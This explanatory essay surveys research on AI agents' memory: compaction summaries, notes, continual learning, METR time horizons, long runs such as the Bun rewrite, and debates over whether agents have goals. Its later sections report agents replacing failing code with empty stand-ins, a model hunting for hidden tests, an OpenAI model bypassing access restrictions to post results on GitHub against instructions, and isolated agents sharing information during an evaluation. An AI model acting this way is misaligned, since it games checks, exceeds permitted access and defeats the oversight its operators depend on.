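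Min and Chen used a classifier to check 26,881 summary entries against the outputs of the apps and the previous summary. Only 3.4 percent of the entries that recorded exact identifiers lacked a source in either, compared with 67.7 percent of those listing open tasks. These shares are upper bounds because the classifier errs towards finding no source. They also don't measure how many entries are wrong, since an app wouldn't normally output the agent's next step, so even a sensible plan would lack a source.

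In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out an entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any output and three others contradicted an output.

Some of these runs might have failed even without a summary, because an agent that misreads a request can act on the misreading whether or not it writes that misreading into a summary. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed 16 percent of the time with its full history and 23 percent of the time with summaries.

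Min and Chen's remedy deletes every entry without a source before the agent reads the summary, but keeps the original assignment word for word. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points on two benchmarks. On these tasks, agents did better when they lost many of their written plans and had to work out the next step again. That probably wouldn't hold for a plan like the forty-step errand, because its order was arbitrary.

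These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that omissions are very common. The difference may come from the tasks. In AppWorld, an agent can usually ask for a missing fact again, so additions cause a larger share of the failures. In web research, an agent that has lost the right answer may never find it again.

### Training models to summarise

The choice of summariser can affect how many problems an agent solves. Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent and had different models write its summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agent solved 49.0 percent with the worst summariser, 50.5 percent when it wrote its own summaries and 55.5 percent with the best summariser.

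They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to do both jobs. At the end of each task, the actions and the summaries received the same reward, which depended only on whether the solution was correct. The table shows the success rates for GLM-4.5-Air, with compaction turned on in every test.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reinforcement learning below | 59.8% | 21.3% |
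| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, but no reward for the summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction and a reward for the summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the improvement came from practice working with summaries, and rewarding the summaries themselves added 1.9 points. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all the improvement came from rewarding the summaries. The trained model wrote longer and more detailed summaries. It also did better than a model trained and tested with a window of 160,000 tokens and no compaction, which scored 64.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 22.1 percent on Terminal-Bench. Results varied by up to 2.8 points between test runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

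A reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which summary was good. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) added a more direct signal, based on the idea that an agent should act after a compaction as it would have acted with its full history. For each token that the agent writes after a compaction, they compare two sets of probabilities from the same network:

distortion = Σ KL( π(· | summary, steps since) ‖ π(· | full history, steps since) )

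Here π is the model's next-token probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The sum runs over the tokens of the agent's actions up to the next compaction. Training rewards summaries that cause little distortion. It also adjusts the agent's later actions towards what the same model would have done with the full history.

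Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Training on task success alone gave an accuracy of 58.2 percent in web research and 46.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the method raised these to 62.8 and 51.1 percent. A version trained and tested with 128,000 tokens and no compaction reached 63.8 and 55.5 percent, so the method closed most of the gap in web research and about half of it on SWE-bench Verified.

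The average length of the web research summaries fell from 1,146 tokens to 709, so a good summary doesn't have to be long. Rewarding summaries for low distortion without also training the later actions lowered web research accuracy by 1.5 points. The agent evidently has to learn to use summaries as well as write them.

Both training methods reward a summary for what happens afterwards, and their main evaluations measure whether the agent completes the task. Keeping a rule such as "don't touch b.py" doesn't increase the summary's reward if the agent can pass the tests with or without it. The distortion measure could reward keeping such a rule, but only if the rule affects what the agent does before the next compaction.

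## Learning from experience without changing the weights

Good summaries can help an agent finish a long task, but the agent starts the next one with the same weights. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, by any mechanism. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and says that most current AI systems lack it. If the weights stay frozen, any improvement has to come from the context or from saved files.

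### A learning procedure in the activations

With suitable frozen weights, attention can carry out a step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, on examples in the context. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers, (x_1, y_1) to (x_n, y_n), and the task is to predict y for a new x. The simplest rule to fit is y = wx. Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and changes w to reduce the squared error, ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)². With step size η, one step gives

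w = η Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction for the new x is

w x = η Σ y_i (x_i x)

Attention without softmax computes the same sum if x is the query, the x_i are the keys and the y_i are the values. For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. This prediction follows the rule in the examples, that y is twice x, although none of the network's weights changed. The network has this information only while the examples are in its context.

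In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues trained small attention networks on regression problems and found that a one-layer network closely matched one step of gradient descent. Extra layers allow extra steps, so a network's depth limits how much it can learn in one forward pass. These networks had no softmax and were trained only on regression, and it is unclear how much of this happens when a large language model processes ordinary text.

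In 2016, Duan and colleagues trained an agent to learn in its activations, with a method they called RL². The agent, a recurrent network, had two attempts to find a target in the same maze. At each step, it received an image of what was in front of it, its last action, its last reward and a signal marking the end of an attempt. Its hidden activations carried over from the first attempt to the second and reset only when a new maze began. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over both attempts.

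With its weights fixed, the agent took fewer steps on average to reach the target on its second attempt than on its first. Only the hidden activations could have carried over what it had found on the first attempt. In some of the larger mazes, however, it found the target once and then had to search for it again.

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues recorded agents as they learned by changing their weights, then trained a transformer to predict the recorded actions. On new tasks, the transformer improved from one episode to the next with its own weights fixed. Critics doubt that it learned how to learn, because it may have memorised the strategies that work in such tasks and only needed to find out which one applied. Someone could test this by ending the training records before the recorded agents reach their best performance. If the transformer copied the learning procedure, it should improve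 beyond the level the agents had reached when the records ended.

### The dispute over continual learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck for AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that the problem may be less difficult than it seems and that longer contexts might be enough.

The pessimists' main argument starts with programs that learned to play Atari games or chess by changing their weights over very many steps, with later changes building on earlier ones. Suppose a developer trains a transformer to imitate such a program and then freezes the transformer's weights. To keep improving as the program would, the transformer has to reproduce the effect of millions of further weight updates in its activations, and one forward pass has far too few sequential steps for that.

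Pessimists say that notes don't make up for frozen weights, because a note is just more text for the same weights to read. A model might have a linear algebra textbook in its context but have seen nothing about the subject in training. A sentence about eigenvectors assumes that the reader understands matrix multiplication, and therefore matrices. The model has one forward pass to work all this out before it writes a token, and for the next token it processes the same text with the same weights. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she reads, so the sentence is easier for her a month later.

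Optimists reply that writing gives the model more sequential steps, which it can use to produce its own explanation of the subject. A good explanation is easier to process than the textbook. The cached keys and values at the end of the explanation can then represent the new concept, so later tokens can look it up much as they use concepts stored in the weights.

The universality proofs count against the pessimists if they mean that this kind of learning is strictly impossible, since an algorithm that trains another network is still an algorithm. But simulating the training would be impractical. A network with a million weights that goes through a million updates produces a trillion new numbers, and a model simulating it in text would need at least one token for each. An agent doesn't have to reproduce another system's updates to become equally good at a task, because what that system learned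 may be short enough to write down.

Another problem with the linear algebra argument is that a model can often work through a concept's definition in writing, so it doesn't have to grasp the concept in one pass before using it. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers, not all zero, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant. A model needs only simple arithmetic at each step to check whether (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It can write 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, then note that (3, 3) is three times (1, 1).

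However, a model that can check a definition may still not know which theorem to try next. People who have to look up every term are slow at this, and a model might be too. The pessimists therefore have good reason to expect notes to be an inefficient way to learn a large body of new ideas, though they haven't shown that notes can't work. Nobody seems to have trained a large model without linear algebra and then given it the textbook. Existing experiments test something easier, whether notes from earlier tasks help an agent with later ones.

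### Notes written after feedback

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents, and it succeeded only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. It went through the full set of tasks four times, with a new conversation each time. After each conversation, it could save a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" in a store it could search later.

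One version of the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. Another also saw the correct actions after each failure and how they compared with its own.

| Model | Memory and feedback | Average success over four rounds | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Notes, told only whether it succeeded | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Notes, shown the solution after failures | 17.0% | 32 |
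| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Notes, shown the solution after failures | 39.7% | 62 |

When Mistral Large could see the solutions, its success rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory. The average success rate understates the change because it includes the first round. With solutions, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 in the first and 48 in the fourth.

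An agent that has seen the right actions for a task may just be recalling them when it gets the same task again. Tablan and colleagues argue against this partly because Sonnet's notes also helped a different model. With those notes, Mistral Large succeeded 28.9 percent of the time, more than with its own. But it faced the same 97 tasks as Sonnet, so this result shows that another model can use the notes and provides little evidence about whether they help with other tasks.

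The first round suggests that lessons from other tasks don't help much. By the time the agent reached the last tasks of that round, its store contained lessons from most of the others, yet its success in the round was statistically no better than without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where most tasks depend on their own rule. They work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each version of the experiment only once.

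### What agents choose to keep

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested familiar and unfamiliar tasks separately. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turned one coloured grid into another. The agent saw a stream of 200 puzzles, in which 25 rules appeared eight times each, always with a new grid, so remembering a rule helped but remembering an answer did not. The agent could ask for examples of the rule and submit answers. The penalty was 1 for each example and each wrong answer, and 16 for an unsolved puzzle.

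To measure learning, they ran each agent once with its notes and once with the notes wiped before every puzzle. The share learned is

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

U is an agent's average resource use with notes, and U₀ is its average without them. U* is the average with perfect memory, where the agent uses U₀ the first time it meets a rule and nothing after that. Suppose an agent without notes uses 40 percent of the maximum on average. With perfect memory it would use about 5 percent, since one puzzle in eight has a new rule. An agent with notes that uses 26 percent has therefore learned (40 − 26) / (40 − 5) = 0.4 of what it could.

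They first ran three publicly available agent programs, with GPT-6 Luna as the model, and told the agents that the puzzles would recur. The notes the agents chose to keep saved at most 1.7 percent of the maximum cost.

The three programs failed for different reasons. One, prime-agent, discards a session's notes unless the model marks them for later sessions, and in 600 sessions the model never did. This was partly the researchers' fault, because some of the program's tools, including one for reviewing lessons, failed to load. Another, hermes-agent, loaded its notes almost every time a rule came back, but the notes were mostly general advice about solving puzzles. The third, openclaw, never moved anything into the file that later sessions read.

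With GLM-5.3 Flash as the model, prime-agent saved descriptions of all 25 rules. But the software showed only six notes at the start of each session, and it selected them without information about the upcoming puzzle. A note on the right rule appeared on only 40 of the 154 occasions when the store had one. When one appeared, the agent used 10.6 percent of the maximum cost, compared with 23.7 percent on the other occasions.

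Lenton and colleagues then told the agents to write a Python program for each rule, check it against every example they had seen, save it, and run it first when the rule came back. With GPT-6 Luna, the share learned rose to between 0.17 and 0.62, depending on the agent program and how much the model reasoned. A saved program has an advantage over a written description because the model doesn't have to interpret it or ask for another example to check its understanding.

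### When notes do harm

Notes can make an agent perform worse if its environment changes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for a task, and then changed which tool was right without telling it. An agent that kept every note did well until the change. After a complete reversal, it succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for an agent with no memory and 95 percent for an agent that withdrew a note after repeated failures.

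Replacing old notes with newer ones also gave only 21 percent. That memory recorded only successes, so it added nothing new while the agent followed the outdated note and failed.

Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated note, η the chance that it then follows the note, and b the amount that a fully up-to-date memory would add to its success rate. Keeping every note is worse than having no memory if

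ξη > b

In the simulation, an up-to-date memory added 95 − 31 = 64 percentage points, and outdated notes took away 95 − 21 = 74.

A simple program made the choices in this simulation, so the results don't show how often a language model would follow an outdated note. Zhou and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer questions about facts that had changed. It got 58 percent right when the memory kept every version of a fact and 89 percent when it kept only the latest. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an even larger gap for Qwen2.5. The model answered 37 of 100 questions correctly with the full history in its context and 97 with only the statement it needed, though the two prompts also differed in other ways.

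A model that deletes outdated notes may also delete facts that are still true. In one test in *StaleBench* (2026), a language model decided which stored facts to rewrite or delete as new ones came in, and a model then answered questions from the memory. The answers were right 98 percent of the time when GLM-4.6 managed the memory, but 81 percent when a smaller model did, partly because the smaller model had deleted facts that were still true.

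Some notes are wrong from the start. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that learned by writing notes while they played in a virtual world. One agent wrote that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead, and it was among the worst tower builders in its group. When the researchers erased this claim from its notes, it built taller towers. When they erased a useful technique from another agent's notes, that agent built shorter ones. This is good evidence that the notes affected the agents' behavior, just as a change in a model's behavior after a feature is suppressed is evidence that the feature affected it.

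An agent can also forget that a note began as a guess. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that inferred a limit on its moves from a bar on the screen, filed the limit under "confirmed mechanics" and treated it as a fact from then on. A later version of the agent kept its rules as scripts, which it could run against the game's recorded history. If a script's output didn't match that history, the rule needed revising.

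Agents can also check written notes against a record, if someone has kept one. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, repeats an example from Anthropic in which Claude was playing a Pokémon game. Claude had noted the wrong location for a building and got lost. The note was later reviewed against the session transcript and corrected.

### What training the weights adds

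Lenton and colleagues also gave the agents 100 puzzles with rules that had never come up in the stream, and notes helped far less than training. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate what the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash would have done in each situation Qwen encountered while playing the puzzles. The training changed a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed.

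For comparison, GLM played the whole stream and saved its notes and programs for Qwen to use. In one version, the researchers put everything GLM had saved, about 89,000 tokens, into Qwen's context. The table shows how much of the cost each method cut compared with a version of Qwen that kept nothing.

| What Qwen3.5-9B had | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
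| GLM's notes and programs, with instructions to look them up | 34% | −5% |
| All of GLM's files in its context | 64% | 2% |
| Weights trained on GLM's replies | 57% | 29% |

With all the files in its context, Qwen did about as well on familiar rules as it did after training, but only training gave a measurable saving on new rules.

Part of that saving came from learning to use the agent program. Before training, Qwen often wrote replies that the program couldn't read, and it solved only 18 of the 100 new puzzles, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up without tools. After training, it solved 47 to 52, so it must also have become better at solving the puzzles.

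Qwen also had a teacher to imitate. Lenton and colleagues tried training it by reinforcement learning and on its own output, but neither worked. Their result shows that training can transfer a skill that notes didn't, but an agent working on unfamiliar problems may have no teacher.

Notes can help a little with new tasks. Over many repeated tests, GLM's own notes saved it about 8 percent on new rules. Lenton and colleagues also cite *ArcMemo* (2025), in which notes about general concepts improved a model's score on similar puzzles. ArcMemo's memory started from solutions people had written, so the model didn't have to discover everything itself.

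The puzzles' rules share building blocks, such as shifting an object or filling cells, so a library of these parts should help with new rules. When the researchers asked GLM to build one, it stored 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs only called a single function that contained the whole solution. The researchers then gave GLM the building blocks from which the stream's rules had been made. GLM used them in fewer than one puzzle in ten, with no measurable savings. The pessimists would expect this result, since GLM rarely used the new concepts even though they were in its context. But GLM could already program in ordinary Python, so switching may have offered little benefit, and a stronger model might make better use of the library.

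No developer appears to have released a frontier model that updates its weights from its own work while people are using it. Tablan and colleagues list several reasons to avoid this. Each update requires training hardware and a new round of safety tests, and it may damage abilities the model already has (catastrophic forgetting). If many people share the model, an update could also reveal one user's information to another.

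Developers use what they learn from one version of a model to train the next, so a product can improve over the years even though each version stays fixed. Researchers are also working on faster updates. In February 2026, Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter for it without a separate training run. It isn't clear whether a model could build up expertise through thousands of such updates, each depending on the ones before.

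## Records of deployed agents

Most experiments with notes use short tasks, but some agents now work for hours or days on real software. Records of these runs show how far the agents get, and a few also show where the plan was kept.

### Time horizons of agents with tools

METR timed skilled professionals on mostly software tasks when it introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The curve it fits to each agent's repeated attempts at these tasks has the form

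odds of success = (H / t)^β

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50 percent horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50 percent.

In January, METR (2026) published new time horizon estimates for 14 models, using a larger set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at 5 hours and 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20 percent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by April Claude Opus 4.6 led with about 12 hours, compared with three hours for GPT-5 and four minutes for GPT-4. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". These agents could use tools and write out their reasoning, unlike the models with three-minute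 horizons in the tests without chain of thought.

The 16 hours measure difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. It also says that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows about the earlier attempts. An agent needs a record of those attempts, in its context or in files. METR chooses among several agent programs, and a published horizon measures the model and the program together, so it doesn't show how much the program's handling of memory contributed.

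Random slips are only part of the reason agents fail at long tasks. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same small chance of an error, most of these tasks would have mixed results.

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Estimating H, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, requires tasks that the agent fails, and the best agents now solve some of the hardest ones. Suppose that the longest tasks take 16 hours and an agent solves three quarters of them. The odds of success are then 3 to 1, so H = 16 × 3^(1/β), where β is the slope of the curve. That gives 48 hours if β is 1 and 144 hours if β is 0.5, and the data may not be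 good enough to distinguish these slopes. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6, whose 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate also depends on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026) reported in June that this model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. For example, it sometimes looked for the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task.

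| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is the least useful as evidence about planning, because an agent that finds the answer can skip most of the work in a long task.

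*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published in November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task called for judgment. When the models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

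Even a steady exponential trend in time horizons is hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

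Agents do worse on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. These figures would put the 50 percent horizon at a few hours at most. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, because real work is messier than tasks that a program can grade.

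He's probably right about the direction, but the two sets of hours aren't comparable. METR times people who are new to the project. An OpenAI researcher already knows the code and the earlier discussions, and may get much more done in an hour. Like the people METR times, an agent lacks this background unless someone gives it the relevant notes.

### Moving Bun to another language

The most detailed account of a long run is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), written by the engineer who supervised the run. It describes how agents translated Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes.

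The job took 11 days in May 2026 and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

He began with three files, then extended the procedure to all 1,448. He used about 50 workflows, each a scripted loop that assigned tasks to copies of the model. Typically, one agent wrote or fixed code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once across four working copies of the code.

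No single agent could have had the whole job in its context. Together they wrote 690 million tokens, hundreds of times as many as fit in a window of a million. They also read about 113 tokens for every token they wrote, and for 92 percent of that input the servers could reuse a stored cache. Much of the plan was in files and scripts:

| Record | What it contained | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
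| PORTING.md | Rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust | Three hours of conversation between Sumner and Claude |
| LIFETIMES.tsv | How long each piece of data has to stay in memory | A workflow that analysed every file |
| Error files | About 16,000 compiler errors, sorted by package | The compiler |
| Test reports | Where each failing test had stopped | Test runs |
| Git history | Every finished change | The agents |
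| Workflow scripts | The order of steps and the rules for agents | Claude, at Sumner's request |

An agent fixing an error didn't have to remember the previous thousand errors, because the file listed what was left and the script assigned the next batch. Sumner chose the larger stages and spent most of the 11 days reading the output and having Claude change the scripts when something went wrong.

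The reviewers worked in separate contexts. They saw the change but none of the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found code, which the compiler had accepted, that passed a block of memory to a library for later use and then released it too early. Separate contexts may also reduce the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, since a reviewer doesn't have the author's earlier mistakes in its history.

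The agents shared files, and two minutes into the full translation, some of them ran Git commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work. Sumner had Claude add a rule against such commands to the workflow. Later, when the task was to get all the packages to compile, agents took functions that had errors and replaced them with empty stand-ins. This met the stated goal but brought Bun no closer to working. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours the agents stopped using the stand-ins.

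In one case, an agent wrote down an intention that nobody carried out. It set a limit in the code to 64 and added a comment saying that a later phase would supply the proper value. The placeholder stayed in the merged code and cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. The comment was still there, but the workflows evidently had no step that made an agent find it and act on it, a problem amnesic patients also have when they forget to open their notebooks.

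The rewrite was tested mainly with Bun's existing tests, which are written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged on the new version. The Linux run had 60,624 tests, with about 1.39 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and on 14 May the tests passed on all six platforms. Sumner says he skipped or deleted none of the tests. He has since counted 19 new bugs from the rewrite, all now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

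Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is outside evidence for Sumner's claim that the new version shipped, but it doesn't show how the agents produced it.

Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. By METR's definition, though, much of the translation was a large number of short tasks, because each Zig file specified what the new Rust file had to do. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the agents have a time horizon of several years. Splitting the program into about 100 packages, as Sumner wanted, was harder because parts of the code depended on each other in circles. Agents in one workflow planned where each of these parts should go and wrote the plan down, and agents in another workflow then used it to move them.

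### Persistence in long runs

OpenAI staff have used a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user. In one test, it was supposed to report its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the public benchmark's instructions were for participants to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked outside access, then published the results on GitHub.

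An agent can persist like this as long as its context keeps the objective and a record of the failed attempts. OpenAI doesn't report where the model kept its plan from hour to hour, or whether the instruction about Slack was still in its context when it posted to GitHub.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training for this helped the new model follow them for longer. The post doesn't distinguish instructions that had dropped out of the context from those that were still there but no longer affected the model's actions. In either case, a model can pursue an objective for hours and still stop following a condition attached to it. Compaction summaries similarly preserved instructions about what to build better than instructions about what to leave alone.

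After these incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it. Each action may look harmless by itself, so a monitor without a record of the earlier actions would miss what they were leading to.

Agents can also use each other's messages as a record. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared information on a message board during an evaluation.

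### Missing comparisons

None of these accounts includes a matching run without the memory. Nobody translated Bun a second time without PORTING.md, for example, so we can't tell how much the agents needed it. Claude may have known most of the rules from training. The controlled tests of compaction vary what an agent can read, but on much smaller jobs.

The cases are also selected. Sumner planned to spend a week testing the model and didn't expect the rewrite to work. If it had failed, he would probably have written less about it, or nothing. OpenAI chose its examples because something went wrong in them, and it doesn't say how many long runs went as intended.

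The companies supply most of the figures, and people help with much of the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic and found that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can check little of the investigation.

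## Whether systems with frozen weights have goals, and how to measure it

The agents that rewrote Bun ran on the same weights and kept much of their plan in shared files. If something had the goal of translating Bun, it could have been the weights, a single agent, or the whole system of agents and files. People who disagree about whether language models have goals are often talking about different systems.

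### Which system might have the goal

We say that a system has the goal of delivering the parcel to room B if it chooses actions because they lead to delivery, and changes them when something gets in the way.

| System | What it contains about the parcel | Whether it could have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing; the same weights may be running a second errand, to keep parcels out of room B | No, though they may make the model likely to follow instructions in general |
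| One forward pass | Activations computed from the assignment | It may represent the goal, but it ends after one token and never gets to respond to the result |
| One conversation, with the software that runs it | The assignment, the list of steps and the results so far | Yes, until the conversation ends |
| An agent with saved files | The same, plus notes that outlast the conversation | Yes, and it can continue tomorrow |

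If someone replaces the weights halfway through the errand but keeps the text, the new model can read the list and unlock the door, whereas the original model can't continue the errand if all the text is deleted. The goal of delivering this parcel therefore persists only if the text does. But text does nothing by itself, so the best candidate for what has the goal is the agent, meaning the combination of weights, text and software. The amnesia argument's conclusion that "a deployed model has no goals" could then be true of the weights but false of the agent.

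### Arguments against agency

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, go through a similar series of systems, from a model that answers single prompts to one with context, external memory and tools. They argue that none of these is an agent in the normal sense. To call something an agent, they say, we must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it through a session, recognise it in the next session and describe it without contradiction. Language models make this difficult because they keep no record between calls, sample words at random, react strongly to small changes in wording and interact with the world only through text. External memory helps a little, but, they write, "Memory is just another form of context", and the model itself stays the same.

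If a language model's weights changed after every conversation, it would still choose its words at random, a small change in wording could still change what it does, and it would still receive everything as text. It would also be harder to recognise as the same system from one week to the next. Frozen weights matter only to Perrier and Bennett's claim that the model is stateless, unlike traditional agents, which change state as they work. But a traditional program usually changes its variables while its code stays fixed, and Perrier and Bennett themselves treat the code as what makes it the same agent over time. A language model agent similarly keeps its changing state in the text while its weights stay fixed.

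Perrier and Bennett make a better point when they note that an agent doesn't fully control the text that holds its commitments. If a user trims the history, or a summary leaves out a rule, those commitments change without the agent deciding to change them. The parcel agent's goal is therefore only as stable as its record. That stability varies between set-ups, and Perrier and Bennett propose measuring it before, during and after deployment.

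*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets a stricter standard. It requires an autonomous agent to produce and maintain itself, to get its norms from the need to keep itself going, and to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions, because its metabolism builds the cell, the cell's needs make sugar good and poison bad, and it steers accordingly. ChatGPT fails the first two, because people build and maintain it and choose the training objective that sets its standards. It partly meets the third, because it reads its own output and so has some influence over what it does next.

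Frozen weights are a small part of this argument. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that nothing the model processes leaves a trace inside it, and they too compare it with Leonard in *Memento*. A model that learned from its work would be affected by what it did, but it still wouldn't build itself or risk falling apart if it failed, and its training objective would come from outside. The bacterium qualifies because it keeps rebuilding itself, whether or not it learns anything.

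Barandiaran and Almendros's conclusion also depends on their theory of mind. They accept that if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny that language models can be agents. Even on their own theory, a system that sets no goals for itself might still pursue one that somebody gave it. A courier, for example, delivers to an address her employer gave her. They would reply that her errand belongs to a larger network of interests and plans that are her own. They may be right, but we still wouldn't know whether the parcel agent will look for another key if the first one breaks.

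### Arguments for attributing goals

In the draft essay *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner agrees that a language model isn't an agent by itself. Its behaviour is stable only as long as its prompt is. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, for example, but it stops once the user deletes the insult from the prompt. A model by itself also lacks memories that carry over between chats, lasting desires, and the ability to stick to a multi-step plan.

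Buckner suggests making the model one part of a larger system, where it would do what inner speech does for people. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that children who talk to themselves are using speech to guide their attention and actions. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying her shoes uses it to remember the order of the steps and stay focused. The parcel agent's "find key, unlock, deliver" works in much the same way and doesn't require the weights to change.

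However, Buckner doesn't think more text is enough. He expects longer contexts and standing instructions to get around the underlying problems without really solving them, and he wants separate modules for functions such as memory and imagination. His essay therefore supports the idea that words can stabilise a system's behaviour, but gives less support to the idea that a model and its notes already make up an agent.

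Interpretationists start from behaviour. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent with goals if doing so gives us useful predictions. If we move the key from the desk to a cupboard, a parcel agent that is trying to deliver the parcel should look elsewhere once it finds the desk empty. An agent that is only repeating a routine will search the desk again or stop. If the first prediction keeps coming true as we change other details, we have good reason to attribute the goal. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the weights change, so frozen weights don't count against it.

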